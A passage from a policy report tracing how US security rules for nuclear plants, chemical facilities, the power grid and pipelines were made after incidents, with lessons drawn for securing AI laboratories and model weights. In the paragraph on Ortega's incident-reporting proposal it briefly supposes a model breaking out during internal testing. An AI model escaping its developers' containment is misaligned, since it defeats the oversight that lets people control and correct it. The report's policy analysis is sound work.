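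But the comparison with nuclear plants is limited. A missile attack on a reactor would be an act of war, and the armed forces exist partly to deter such attacks. Foreign intelligence services routinely steal secrets in peacetime, and no branch of the military guards a private company's network. If a government excused laboratories from defending against spies, they would go undefended unless the government provided some of the defence itself.

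### The tightening after September 11

In February 2002, about five months after the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to strengthen their security. The NRC lists tighter site access and faster, more thorough background checks on employees among the measures. It also told plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, including any caused by an aircraft crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012). The NRC could act this quickly because it issued orders to licence holders, which do not require the months of public comment that a new regulation usually does.

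Permanent law took much longer. The Energy Policy Act, signed on 8 August 2005, directed the NRC to widen the design basis threat. According to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the act also required fingerprint checks for certain security staff and let the NRC authorise heavier weapons for guards, including machine guns. The weapons provision could not take effect until officials had completed guidelines. In March 2007 the NRC wrote a stronger design basis threat into its regulations and added cyber attacks to it.

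The detailed rule on computer security came on 27 March 2009, seven and a half years after September 11, as part of a broad security regulation. It required plants to protect the digital systems they rely on for safety, security and emergency response. The orders had already bound plants to new duties since 2002.

The NRC refused to make existing plants build defences against aircraft, such as large steel barriers. It considered the fire and explosion plans sufficient, and required only new plants to be designed to withstand the crash of a large airliner.

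### What licensing makes possible

In response to the intrusion at Three Mile Island, the vehicle rule required every operator to amend its security plan, and the NRC could inspect and enforce compliance with the plan. American companies have always needed a licence to run commercial nuclear plants, so the government never had to impose licensing on an established industry, whereas AI laboratories grew into large companies without needing one.

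Mitch and colleagues include nuclear power among the security regimes they compare. Their strictest option for AI borrows much of the nuclear regime's structure: an agency would review and approve each laboratory's security plan, inspect the premises and, if necessary, suspend operations. But they note that AI has little history of security lapses causing serious public harm. Support for such a regime would therefore depend more on how policymakers judge future risks.

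In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) bases a narrower proposal partly on the NRC. A company would report an incident within 24 hours, and an agency would investigate the cause. The agency could then require every relevant company to fix the weakness. The NRC did this after Three Mile Island, but Ortega's proposal would not require a full operating licence. The proposal covers only AI models that companies have released to the public, so it could miss a model that breaks out during internal testing.

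### Whether companies' budgets set the threat

The industry has long complained that security rules cost more than the risk justifies. Critics reply that the NRC has sometimes chosen which threats plants must defend against based on what companies were willing to pay for.

The best evidence for the critics comes from a 2006 Government Accountability Office review of how the NRC revised the design basis threat after September 11. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their recommended list after the industry objected, though the agency attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The auditors concluded that the process still created the appearance that the NRC had considered what companies found feasible to defend against, not just what terrorists could do. But they also found that the new threat was larger than the old one, and that the number of attackers generally matched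 what the staff had first recommended. These findings give more support to the suspicion that the industry influenced some details than to the broader charge that companies set the threat.

The argument returned in 2026, this time over whether to loosen the rules. In May 2025, President Trump had ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. In April 2026, the commissioners decided that operators would lead the mock attacks after 2028, with the NRC observing. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that operators' knowledge of their own plants would make the exercises more realistic. Having operators lead the exercises would also make it easier for a company to influence its own test.

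In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed relaxing the rules further. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the NRC's approval they could rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. The NRC estimated that the changes would save $561 million to about $1 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Plants would still have to defend against the design basis threat, but they would have more freedom to decide how.

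The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a statement that the proposal would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the proposal's aim "simply to save reactor owners money". Savings on that scale would not necessarily make plants less safe, since better sensors may replace some guards. But the public would find it harder to check whether plants were safe, because the June proposal would remove some fixed minimums and the mock attacks were already due to pass to the operators under the April decision.

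Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that the President's order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish its revised rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency completed a different rule, on licence applications, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. This suggests that the security proposal was still pending at that point.

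## Chemical plants: five years from September 11 to the first security rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order nuclear plants to tighten their security five months after September 11 because it already licensed them. But no federal agency had clear authority over security at chemical plants, and the first federal rule on it came in April 2007, five years and seven months after the attacks.

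The danger was well known. Companies had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their own estimates of the worst possible accident, and by those estimates a toxic release at any one of 123 plants could put more than a million people at risk.

Congress acted faster on other industries. It passed an aviation security law in November 2001, and in 2002 it required large water systems to assess their vulnerabilities and port facilities to write security plans. Chemical plants took longer mainly because people were already fighting over how to regulate them. The lack of an attack on a chemical plant cannot fully explain the delay. The hijackers' use of aircraft explains the speed on aviation, but terrorists had not attacked ports or water systems either.

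### The dispute over safer chemicals

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2007) notes that toxic releases were at first an environmental issue and became linked to terrorism only after September 11. Environmental groups therefore already had a proposal, which was for plants to replace dangerous substances with less dangerous ones where they could. This approach is known as inherently safer technology. Washington's main sewage plant showed that it could work. Soon after the attacks, the plant switched from chlorine gas, which arrived in railway tank cars, to a form of bleach, so an attack there could no longer release the gas.

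The chemical industry objected that a substitute could cost more, work less well or move the danger elsewhere, for example by requiring many more truck deliveries. It also did not want federal officials to choose its production methods. Companies suspected that environmental groups were citing terrorism to win an argument they had been losing for years.

Senator Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill in October 2001 that would have made high-priority plants assess their weaknesses and consider safer technology. A Senate committee approved it 19–0 in July 2002. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, then campaigned against it, several Republicans on the committee withdrew their support, and the bill never reached a full Senate vote. In 2003 Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, offered a milder bill that would have put the new Department of Homeland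 Security (DHS) in charge. It also stalled after getting through committee.

In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open, and the best-known proposal was ready within weeks. But it had organised opponents, and neither side could pass its own version.

The government might have been able to act without Congress. The Clean Air Act already required plants to prevent accidental releases, and in 2002 EPA officials considered treating security as part of that duty. The administration dropped the idea. The EPA cited the risk that companies would sue, and officials doubted that their existing powers would hold up in court.

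### The voluntary code and the industry's change of mind

In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council adopted a security code as a condition of membership. Members had to rank their sites by risk, assess vulnerabilities, make improvements and have an outsider confirm that they had made them. The outsider did not have to judge whether the improvements were adequate.

The code was a serious effort, but it covered few sites. In March 2003 GAO reported that the council's members ran about 1,000 of the roughly 15,000 sites that had to file accident plans with the EPA. Nobody knew how well prepared the other sites were.

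By 2005 the council supported a federal rule. Its members had spent heavily on security, while competitors outside the code could avoid the expense. New Jersey made security standards mandatory for its chemical plants in November 2005, and companies operating nationwide preferred one federal standard to a different one in each state. They may also have wanted a law passed while Congress was still likely to write a mild one. In March 2006 the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, publicly asked for authority to regulate.

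### A page and a half in a spending bill

Two Senate bills competed in 2006. One came from Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and the other from Democrats who wanted stronger requirements for safer technology. Both would have had DHS identify high-priority plants, which would then assess their weaknesses and write security plans. The bills otherwise differed in significant and often controversial ways, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

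Neither passed. The Federal Bar Association (2008) attributes the eventual deal to the approaching congressional elections, because members feared criticism for having done nothing and could not be sure which party would control the next Congress. They settled on section 550, a page and a half of text in the annual DHS spending bill. Such a provision, called a rider, can become law without a separate vote because Congress has to pass the bill that carries it. The President signed the bill on 4 October 2006.

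Section 550 avoided the disputed questions. DHS could set performance standards, but it could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not require plants to use safer chemicals. The section also excluded water treatment plants and facilities in ports, and its authority lasted only three years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* explains.

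The law gave DHS six months to write the rule, and the department moved quickly. It published a draft on 28 December 2006 and an interim final rule on 9 April 2007 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The rule took effect in June, but DHS did not finish the list of chemicals until November, so most plants had nothing to report before 2008.

### How the standards worked

The programme was called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. DHS ran it, in later years through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, describes most of the steps:

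1. Screening. DHS listed more than 300 chemicals, with a threshold quantity for each. The list covered chemicals that terrorists could release at the site, steal for use elsewhere, or sabotage. A company that held a listed chemical above its threshold had to fill in an online questionnaire. For ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be made into bombs, the threshold for theft was 2,000 pounds.
2. Risk tiers. DHS used the answers to decide which sites were high-risk and placed those in four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 or so chemical facilities were in a tier. The other 93% had no further security duties under CFATS.
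3. A site security plan. Each high-risk site assessed its weaknesses and explained how it would meet 18 performance standards, which covered matters such as fences, access control, computer security and background checks. Higher tiers had to meet them more fully. A company could choose guards, cameras or walls, provided the result was good enough.
4. Approval. DHS reviewed the plan, sent inspectors to compare it with the site, and approved it or asked for changes.
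5. Inspection and penalties. Inspectors were supposed to return every two years. DHS could order a company to correct a failure, fine it up to $25,000 a day if it did not comply, and in the end shut the site.

Tiers let DHS concentrate on the sites that could do the most harm, and performance standards suited an industry that ranged from refineries to farm suppliers. But someone had to judge each plan individually.

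### The backlog

DHS was not ready to review thousands of security plans. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2012), Rep. Charles Dent, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that companies had submitted more than 4,000 by the end of 2011 and that the department had approved none. He told the secretary that the programme was "not in any sort of working order".

In April 2013 GAO found that about 3,120 plans were still waiting for review. DHS expected to review 30 to 40 a month, so GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years. GAO also criticised DHS for assigning tiers based mostly on how much harm an attack would do and largely ignoring how vulnerable each site was.

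DHS simplified and sped up its reviews. In 2015 GAO expected the remaining approvals to take nine to twelve months, and by 2018 the backlog was gone. But nearly half of the sites that inspectors had revisited by early 2015 were not fully following their approved plans. DHS had not fined any of them, as officials thought it more productive to help companies comply.

The first binding rule came less than six years after September 11, but it took about 14 years for most high-risk plants to have an approved plan. Mitch and colleagues, whose comparison also covers the chemical industry, found that a regime works less well when any of four elements is weak: institutional capacity, clear requirements, ways to check compliance, and enforcement. CFATS had all four on paper, but for years it lacked the staff and methods to use them.

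### West, Texas, and the sites that never reported

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas, set off tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260.

The company had told Texas officials that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, 270 times the amount that required a report to DHS. But it had never filled in the DHS questionnaire, and the department did not know the site existed. The system depended on companies reporting themselves, and DHS had not thoroughly compared its list with those of other federal and state agencies. That August, President Obama ordered agencies to start sharing such information.

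Reporting might not have prevented the disaster. CFATS covered ammonium nitrate fertiliser because it could be stolen, and measures against theft, such as fences and locks, do not prevent fires. Federal investigators later called the fire arson, but others disputed this and nobody has been convicted. An inspector might have noticed that the fertiliser was stored in a wooden building, but was not responsible for fire safety.

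Some companies that did report made errors. GAO estimated in 2015 that more than 2,700 sites with toxic chemicals, about 44% of the total, had misreported how far a release could spread. DHS used that distance to decide which sites were high-risk.

The strictest option that Mitch and colleagues outline for AI would also start with self-reporting, because a developer would register its model and assess itself before an agency assigned a tier. Regulators could hardly overlook a leading AI laboratory the way DHS overlooked a fertiliser store in a town of 2,800 people, but they could more easily miss a powerful model that a known laboratory had not declared.

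### The 2014 statute

For its first eight years, CFATS depended on section 550, which Congress kept extending for short periods. In mid-2014, its authority was due to expire on 4 October (Shea, 2014, *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*). Companies were reluctant to pay for permanent improvements under a rule that might expire within months.

Congress passed a full statute in December 2014, after the explosion at West had added to the pressure for one and the backlog had shown what needed fixing. The statute authorised the programme for four years, created a faster route to approval for sites in the two lower tiers, protected employees who reported violations, and required DHS to look for sites that had failed to report, but it did not require sites to use safer chemicals.

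It also kept an expiry date. Congress extended the programme by 15 months in January 2019, briefly in spring 2020, and by three years that July. President Trump signed the July extension a day before the deadline, according to HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*.

### How one objection ended the programme

The next deadline was 27 July 2023. On 25 July the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension. On 26 July Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the Senate to pass the extension by unanimous consent, which skips debate but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

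Their exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). Paul said the committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked. He argued that companies had protected their plants before September 11 because insurers required it and they wanted to protect their investments. He added that large companies liked regulation because it kept smaller competitors out. He offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his bill, which would require checking every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters replied that several committees had concerns about that bill, that it had nothing to do with chemical plants, and that he would not accept it.

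Chemical Facility Security News (2023) calls this a common ploy for getting a vote on unpopular legislation. Paul could not defeat the extension outright. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary vote, which the bill would very likely have won, but that would have taken days of floor time just before the August recess. The programme ended, despite having almost no opponents, because nobody considered it important enough to justify that time.

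### What inspectors lost and what companies did

CISA announced that it could no longer inspect sites, enforce the standards or require companies to report their chemicals (Chemistry World, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*). It also lost the authority to check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. Four months later, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that 36,000 workers had not been checked against the watchlist (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*).

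Companies now decide for themselves how much security they need. Many asked for the rules back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, urged the Senate in September to pass the House bill. CISA expanded ChemLock, a voluntary service that offers free advice and site assessments. But the agency's active staff for chemical security then fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and it stopped most on-site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

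Nobody has measured whether plants became less secure. CISA had not assessed this by June 2026, and GAO could not use the old inspection records because CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form.

### Was the programme duplicative?

Paul told the Senate that a 2021 GAO report had found much of the programme duplicative. The report did find overlap with eight other federal programmes, but it counted only about 550 of 3,300 CFATS sites that another programme also covered, and CISA let those sites reuse paperwork prepared for other agencies. GAO recommended better coordination, not repeal. It was also concerned about gaps in coverage, because many water treatment plants held dangerous chemicals but were exempt from CFATS.

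Paul had a stronger argument when he asked for proof that the programme worked. In its case for renewal, printed in HSToday, CISA said security at high-risk sites had improved by an average of nearly 60%. That figure measures sites against CISA's own standards, so it reflects the locks, cameras and training that companies added, not the number of attacks these prevented. Attacks on American chemical plants were also rare before 2007, so their rarity since then doesn't prove that the programme worked.

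The evidence on the vetting programme is more concrete. DHS told GAO that it had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the checks for roughly eight years, or some $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. A name on the watchlist does not prove a plot, and DHS did not explain what happened to the 13. Still, no insurer or company could have found them. Inspectors also discovered alarms that nobody was monitoring and background checks that companies had not completed, which suggests that companies would not have done all this without the rules.

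### Attempts at renewal

Supporters tried to restore CFATS by attaching it to larger bills, as Congress had done to create it in 2006. Rep. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to 3E, and in 2024 Rep. Andrew Garbarino of New York proposed reserving $70 million for the programme in a spending bill. Neither amendment restored it. At the end of 2024 Coyle, in *CFATS is dead*, gave up on renewal because Paul was about to become chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the programme.

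In September 2026 GAO recommended a smaller step, a voluntary way for companies to have their workers checked against the watchlist. DHS refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems. That month Paul was also holding up a long-term renewal of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress extended that law until early December in a stopgap spending bill. CFATS had already been without authority for more than three years. Any bill to revive it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

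## Power grid and pipelines: orders issued under powers already held

Congress took five years to give DHS authority over chemical plants, but the agencies in charge of the power grid and of pipelines already had the authority they needed when attacks occurred. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates long-distance electricity transmission, approved a security standard 19 months after a 2013 rifle attack on a California substation. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave pipeline companies their first binding order about three weeks after a 2021 ransomware attack on the country's largest fuel pipeline.

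### The attack on the Metcalf substation

One night in April 2013, at least one gunman fired for about 19 minutes on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) site that helps supply Silicon Valley. The shots disabled 17 large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission and delivery. The attackers disappeared a minute before a police car arrived, according to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Assault on Calif. Power Station Raises Alarm on Potential for Terrorism* (2014). A decade later, the Congressional Research Service (2023) still described them as unknown.

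ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014) puts the damage from the Metcalf attack at more than $15 million. Repairs took 27 days, but no customer lost power, because grid operators routed electricity around the site and asked local power plants to produce more. The attack counts as a moderate incident because it caused real damage but hurt nobody.

The attack raised fears among specialists that a coordinated attack on several sites could black out a large region for a long time. Parfomak (2014) explains in *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* that high-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the transformers in American substations but carry 60% to 70% of the country's electricity. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and in 2010 delivery usually took 5 to 16 months. Parfomak cautions that a coordinated attack would take inside knowledge and some skill, and that nobody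 knew how many attackers had either.

### Ten months of voluntary measures

PG&E at first played the attack down as vandalism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces standards for the grid, took it more seriously. NERC (2014) says it immediately alerted the industry, then helped hold meetings in 13 cities in the United States and Canada. Companies heard how the attack had unfolded and how they might protect themselves, but they were left to decide whether to act.

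FERC knew about the attack because it took part in those meetings. It had approved mandatory security standards for the grid in 2008, but they mainly covered cyber attacks. Other standards required companies to report physical damage and restrict access to important computers. None of these standards specifically required companies to protect transformers in open yards from gunfire.

In December 2013 Foreign Policy magazine reported on the attack and quoted Rep. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. He called it "unprecedented and sophisticated" and said it could have caused serious power cuts under slightly different conditions, according to the public broadcaster KQED. FERC still did not issue an order after the article appeared.

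The Wall Street Journal published a long account of the attack on 4 February 2014, following Foreign Policy's earlier report, according to KPBS's *Sniper Attack On Calif. Power Station Raises Terrorism Fears* (2014). In the Journal's account, Jon Wellinghoff, who had chaired FERC at the time of the attack, called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism ever against the American grid. Three days later, four senators, including Majority Leader Harry Reid, wrote to FERC. On 7 March, 31 days after the article appeared, FERC ordered NERC to produce a standard.

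Van Ness Feldman, a law firm, traces the senators' questions to Wellinghoff's press interviews. FERC can't have learned much from the interviews, because Wellinghoff was its own former chairman, but the public and Congress did, and they now heard a former regulator call the attack terrorism. Foreign Policy had reported on the attack two months earlier, but that publicity alone had not prompted action. FERC might eventually have ordered a standard without the Journal article, but it had gone ten months without doing so.

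Commissioner John Norris warned against overreacting to Metcalf. He thought recent efforts had focused too narrowly on physical attacks and that cyber attacks, solar storms and natural disasters deserved equal attention, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks*. His concern fits the timing, since political pressure changed between January and March 2014 while the risk of a rifle attack hardly did.

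### How the 2003 blackout gave FERC its power

FERC could respond to that pressure quickly because of an earlier, much larger failure that was not caused by an attack. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software fault kept operators from noticing, and the failure spread, affecting some 55 million people in eight states and Canada. NERC already had reliability rules, but they were voluntary. In April 2004 a joint US-Canadian task force recommended that governments make such rules mandatory and back them with penalties.

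Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the same law that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to widen its design basis threat. The act did not let FERC write standards itself. It set up a procedure that divides the work between FERC and the industry:

1. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular problem. NERC can also start one on its own.
2. A drafting team, drawn largely from the industry, writes the text. Anyone with a legitimate interest in the grid's reliability can comment.
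3. The industry and other interested parties vote on the draft, and NERC's board then has to adopt it.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.
5. An approved standard binds the companies it covers. NERC and its regional partners enforce it under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce it independently. Under the 2005 act, penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

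The procedure gives the regulator engineering knowledge it may lack, and companies find it harder to call a rule unworkable when their own engineers drafted it. The procedure also lets the industry decide much of each rule's content. FERC can require a standard, but it cannot directly insert a sentence the industry has left out.

### Drafting a standard in 77 days

FERC's *Reliability Standards for Physical Security Measures* (2014) gave NERC 90 days to develop standards that would require companies to identify their critical facilities, assess how someone might attack them, and carry out a plan to protect them. Someone other than the owner would have to check the work. FERC expected few facilities to count as critical.

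NERC suspended its normal timetable and allowed seven days for comments on the project's scope and 15 on the first draft. About 82% of votes in the first ballot supported the draft, and about 86% supported the final version. NERC filed the standard on 23 May, 77 days after the order.

Alrich (2014), in the blog post *FERC Orders Physical Security Standards*, pointed out that the order's three steps resembled the federal programme for chemical plants. He contrasted them with the grid's prescriptive cyber standards, which specified the measures companies had to take. An outcome-based rule instead sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method to the company. Alrich thought FERC had little choice, because the industry could not have worked out detailed requirements in the time available.

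That is plausible, but FERC also had a reason unrelated to speed. It observed that threats vary with a site's location, size and existing protection, so no single set of measures would suit every substation. A wall that blocks a gunman's view at one site may be useless at another that sits below a hill.

FERC approved the standard on 20 November 2014 in its *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014). Companies did not have to start complying until 1 October 2015, and the last deadlines fell in November 2016, more than three and a half years after the attack.

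### What FERC asked for and did not get

FERC had wanted the power to add sites to a company's list of critical facilities or remove them, but NERC's draft did not provide for this. In July 2014 FERC proposed to make NERC add this power, and most commenters objected. The industry's trade associations questioned whether the law allowed it and how a company could contest a decision based on confidential information. They said FERC could already penalise a company whose list was inadequate. FERC dropped the proposal in November and said it would rely on audits.

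The outside check is also limited. The company has an unaffiliated expert verify its list and review its security plan, but it can reject the expert's recommendations if it documents its reasons.

FERC did win an argument over the word "widespread". The draft covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability" but did not define the word, so a company that read it narrowly could have left important sites off its list. Some utilities said everybody in the industry understood it, but Kansas City Power & Light, which had helped write the draft, agreed with FERC that it was vague. FERC told NERC to remove or clarify the word, and approved a revised standard in July 2015.

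The vague word may have been a result of haste. Commenters might have caught it if they had had more time, and NERC fixed it within eight months. But haste does not explain the missing power over companies' lists. FERC had asked for that power at the outset and the industry opposed it on principle, so more time would probably not have changed the industry's position.

The standard may also have missed coordinated attacks on several sites, the kind that specialists feared most. According to a complaint that FERC (2020) considered, companies did not have to identify facilities whose loss would matter only in such an attack. A company that studied each substation separately could conclude that the grid would survive the loss of any one of them, and so list none.

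It is unclear whether the standard required more protection at Metcalf. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on California Substation Fuels Grid Security Debate* said that Metcalf was not a critical facility, while the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* later said that it was. The standard applies to sites whose loss could destabilise the wider grid. The grid coped without Metcalf for 27 days, but it might not have coped if the substation had been lost on a hot August afternoon.

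By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical substations and found no serious violations. The public cannot check this, because the detailed findings are confidential. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as it needed to be according to the industry's own risk assessments. In September 2016 someone shot at a smaller substation in Utah, and about 13,000 customers lost power for up to eight hours. The standard that Metcalf prompted did not cover that substation, because it operated at 69 kilovolts and the standard applies only from 200 kilovolts up.

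### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The attack hit the company's business systems, not the equipment that moves fuel, but Colonial shut the pipeline to stop the infection from spreading. The pipeline, which runs 5,500 miles and supplies much of the East Coast with fuel, stayed shut for most of a week. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of gasoline. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the government later recovered.

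TSA had been responsible for pipeline security for nearly 20 years and had relied on voluntary guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that TSA did not track which companies followed the guidelines, and that critics said they were unenforceable and produced uneven results. Federal auditors had reported in 2018 that the pipeline security staff had at one point shrunk to a single position.

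Yet TSA had a strong legal power that it had not used to impose cybersecurity requirements on pipelines. The statute, as quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, lets the agency issue a directive "without providing notice or an opportunity for comment" if its head decides that transportation security requires immediate action. This power comes from the aviation security law that Congress passed in November 2001. Lawmakers were thinking of hijacked aircraft, but they wrote the provision broadly enough to cover a pipeline company's computers.

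### The first directive

TSA announced its first directive on 27 May, and it took effect the next day. TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021) and the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) describe its three requirements. Companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, the DHS agency that also ran the chemical plant programme, and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour. They also had 30 days to review their security and report any gaps to the government, with plans to fix them.

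Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* adds that companies had 12 hours to report an incident, a limit TSA later extended to 24. The directive applied only to the 100 or so most critical operators and was to expire after a year, according to JD Supra.

The directive's requirements would not have kept DarkSide out. The hackers had used an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and the directive did not require companies to close such accounts. It did give the government information that TSA had never collected. Officials could also write the requirements quickly, because they did not need to know how a particular company had built its network. TSA could use its own voluntary guidelines as the standard for the review of security gaps, which fits Kingdon's point about proposals that are ready before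 the crisis.

### What started the clock

The Colonial Pipeline incident became public almost as soon as it happened, because the company could not shut a pipeline serving the East Coast without people noticing. Drivers saw the effects at gas stations, and officials did not need press reports to know that the public cared.

The Metcalf attack caused no blackout, and the authorities could treat it as a matter for the industry until the press made it a national story. FERC ordered a standard one month after the Journal article, which is the better measure of how fast it could move under pressure. The attack had happened almost 11 months before the order, and that interval is the better measure of how long the grid went without a rule.

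A theft of model weights would resemble Metcalf more than Colonial, because outsiders might never notice it. A few officials might know about it for months, as officials at FERC did, and have the power to act but feel little pressure to use it.

The agencies' different powers also explain part of the difference in speed. After FERC decided to act, it needed more than eight months to obtain and approve a standard because the industry had to write it, whereas TSA could write its directive itself. Regulating under existing powers can therefore be much slower or faster depending on who drafts the rule, which matters for the powers US officials have tried to use over AI models.

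### The second directive and its replacement

TSA issued a second directive on 20 July 2021, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. It went beyond reporting and required companies to adopt specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, write a plan for recovering from an attack, and review the design of their networks (Department of Homeland Security, 2021). TSA kept most of the details from the public to avoid helping attackers.

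Operators complained that the directive was too prescriptive. It imposed detailed measures and deadlines on companies with very different equipment, and many of the measures suited office computers better than the machines that control valves and pumps. While an office can restart its computers overnight to install a security update, a pipeline's control system may run continuously for years. An update not tested on that system could cause a shutdown, which the directive was meant to prevent.

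TSA had some reason to be specific. The Colonial attack had just shown that a basic lapse could disrupt fuel supplies for millions of people, and years of flexible guidance had not prevented it. A company can start on a list of required measures at once, and an inspector can easily check whether it has finished. But TSA had skipped the public comment period, when engineers might have pointed out which measures would not work on control systems. It learned of many of the problems after companies were already required to comply.

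A year later TSA replaced the list with an outcome-based directive. PubKGroup's *TSA Transitions To Results-Based Approach in Revised Pipeline Cybersecurity Directive* attributes the change to feedback from the industry. The July 2022 version named four results that companies had to achieve:

- separate the control systems from office networks, so that pipelines can keep running if the office side is hacked
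- keep unauthorised users out of critical systems
- monitor those systems and detect intrusions
- install security updates in an order that reflects the risk

Each company proposed a plan for achieving these results in its own way. TSA had to approve the plan and could then enforce it. Later versions kept this approach, and one of them requires companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year. Jason Christopher of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told SecurityWeek that it gave operators useful flexibility to rely on industry standards they already followed.

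Because TSA acted quickly, companies spent about a year under a directive they found hard to apply. Speed was only part of the problem, though. TSA had written the first directive even faster, and that one lasted with only modest changes because TSA used it to ask companies for information. The difficulties arose when TSA used the same emergency procedure to prescribe engineering.

Judging each company's plan had overwhelmed DHS when it regulated chemical plants, but it was far easier for TSA, which had only about 100 critical pipeline operators. There are even fewer leading AI laboratories, so an agency could review their plans one by one if it could hire people who understood them.

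### An emergency regime and an unfinished permanent rule

TSA's directives expire after about a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), for example, continued the second series from July 2024. GAO counts five directives for pipelines and railways that TSA has issued, revised and extended. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty, apparently because it counts each new version separately.

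Renewal by an agency is more reliable than the arrangement that ended the chemical plant programme, in that no single senator can block it. But one official can let the directives lapse without a vote or a public explanation, so companies that plan years ahead have some reason to prefer a permanent rule.

TSA began work on a rule in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the Colonial attack. The rule would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipelines. Those at higher risk would have to evaluate their cybersecurity every year, carry out a TSA-approved plan, and have independent assessors check it. Bus companies would mostly just have to report incidents. The expected cost is $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 a year per operator.

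The public comment period closed in February 2025, and TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026. President Trump had meanwhile ordered agencies to reduce regulation, and the Congressional Research Service thinks that order could delay or narrow the rule.

Congress also responded to the wave of attacks that included Colonial, passing a law in March 2022 that required companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rule, and in June 2026 it was still hearing companies' views on a proposal that would cover about 316,000 of them. No company yet had to report anything under the law. TSA, by contrast, had required about a hundred pipeline operators to report incidents since late May 2021.

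## Foreign espionage at weapons laboratories, defence contractors and telephone companies

Foreign espionage, like a theft of model weights, may go unnoticed by the public, and most of the loss falls on the country rather than on the organisation that guarded its secrets badly.

Reports of foreign espionage led to government action in three American cases. A suspected Chinese theft of nuclear warhead designs became public in 1999, and Congress passed a law seven months later. The press reported a theft of data on the F-35 fighter in 2009, and defence contractors got new security terms four and a half years later. Chinese intrusions into telephone networks came to light in 2024, and regulators issued a ruling in under four months but withdrew it ten months later.

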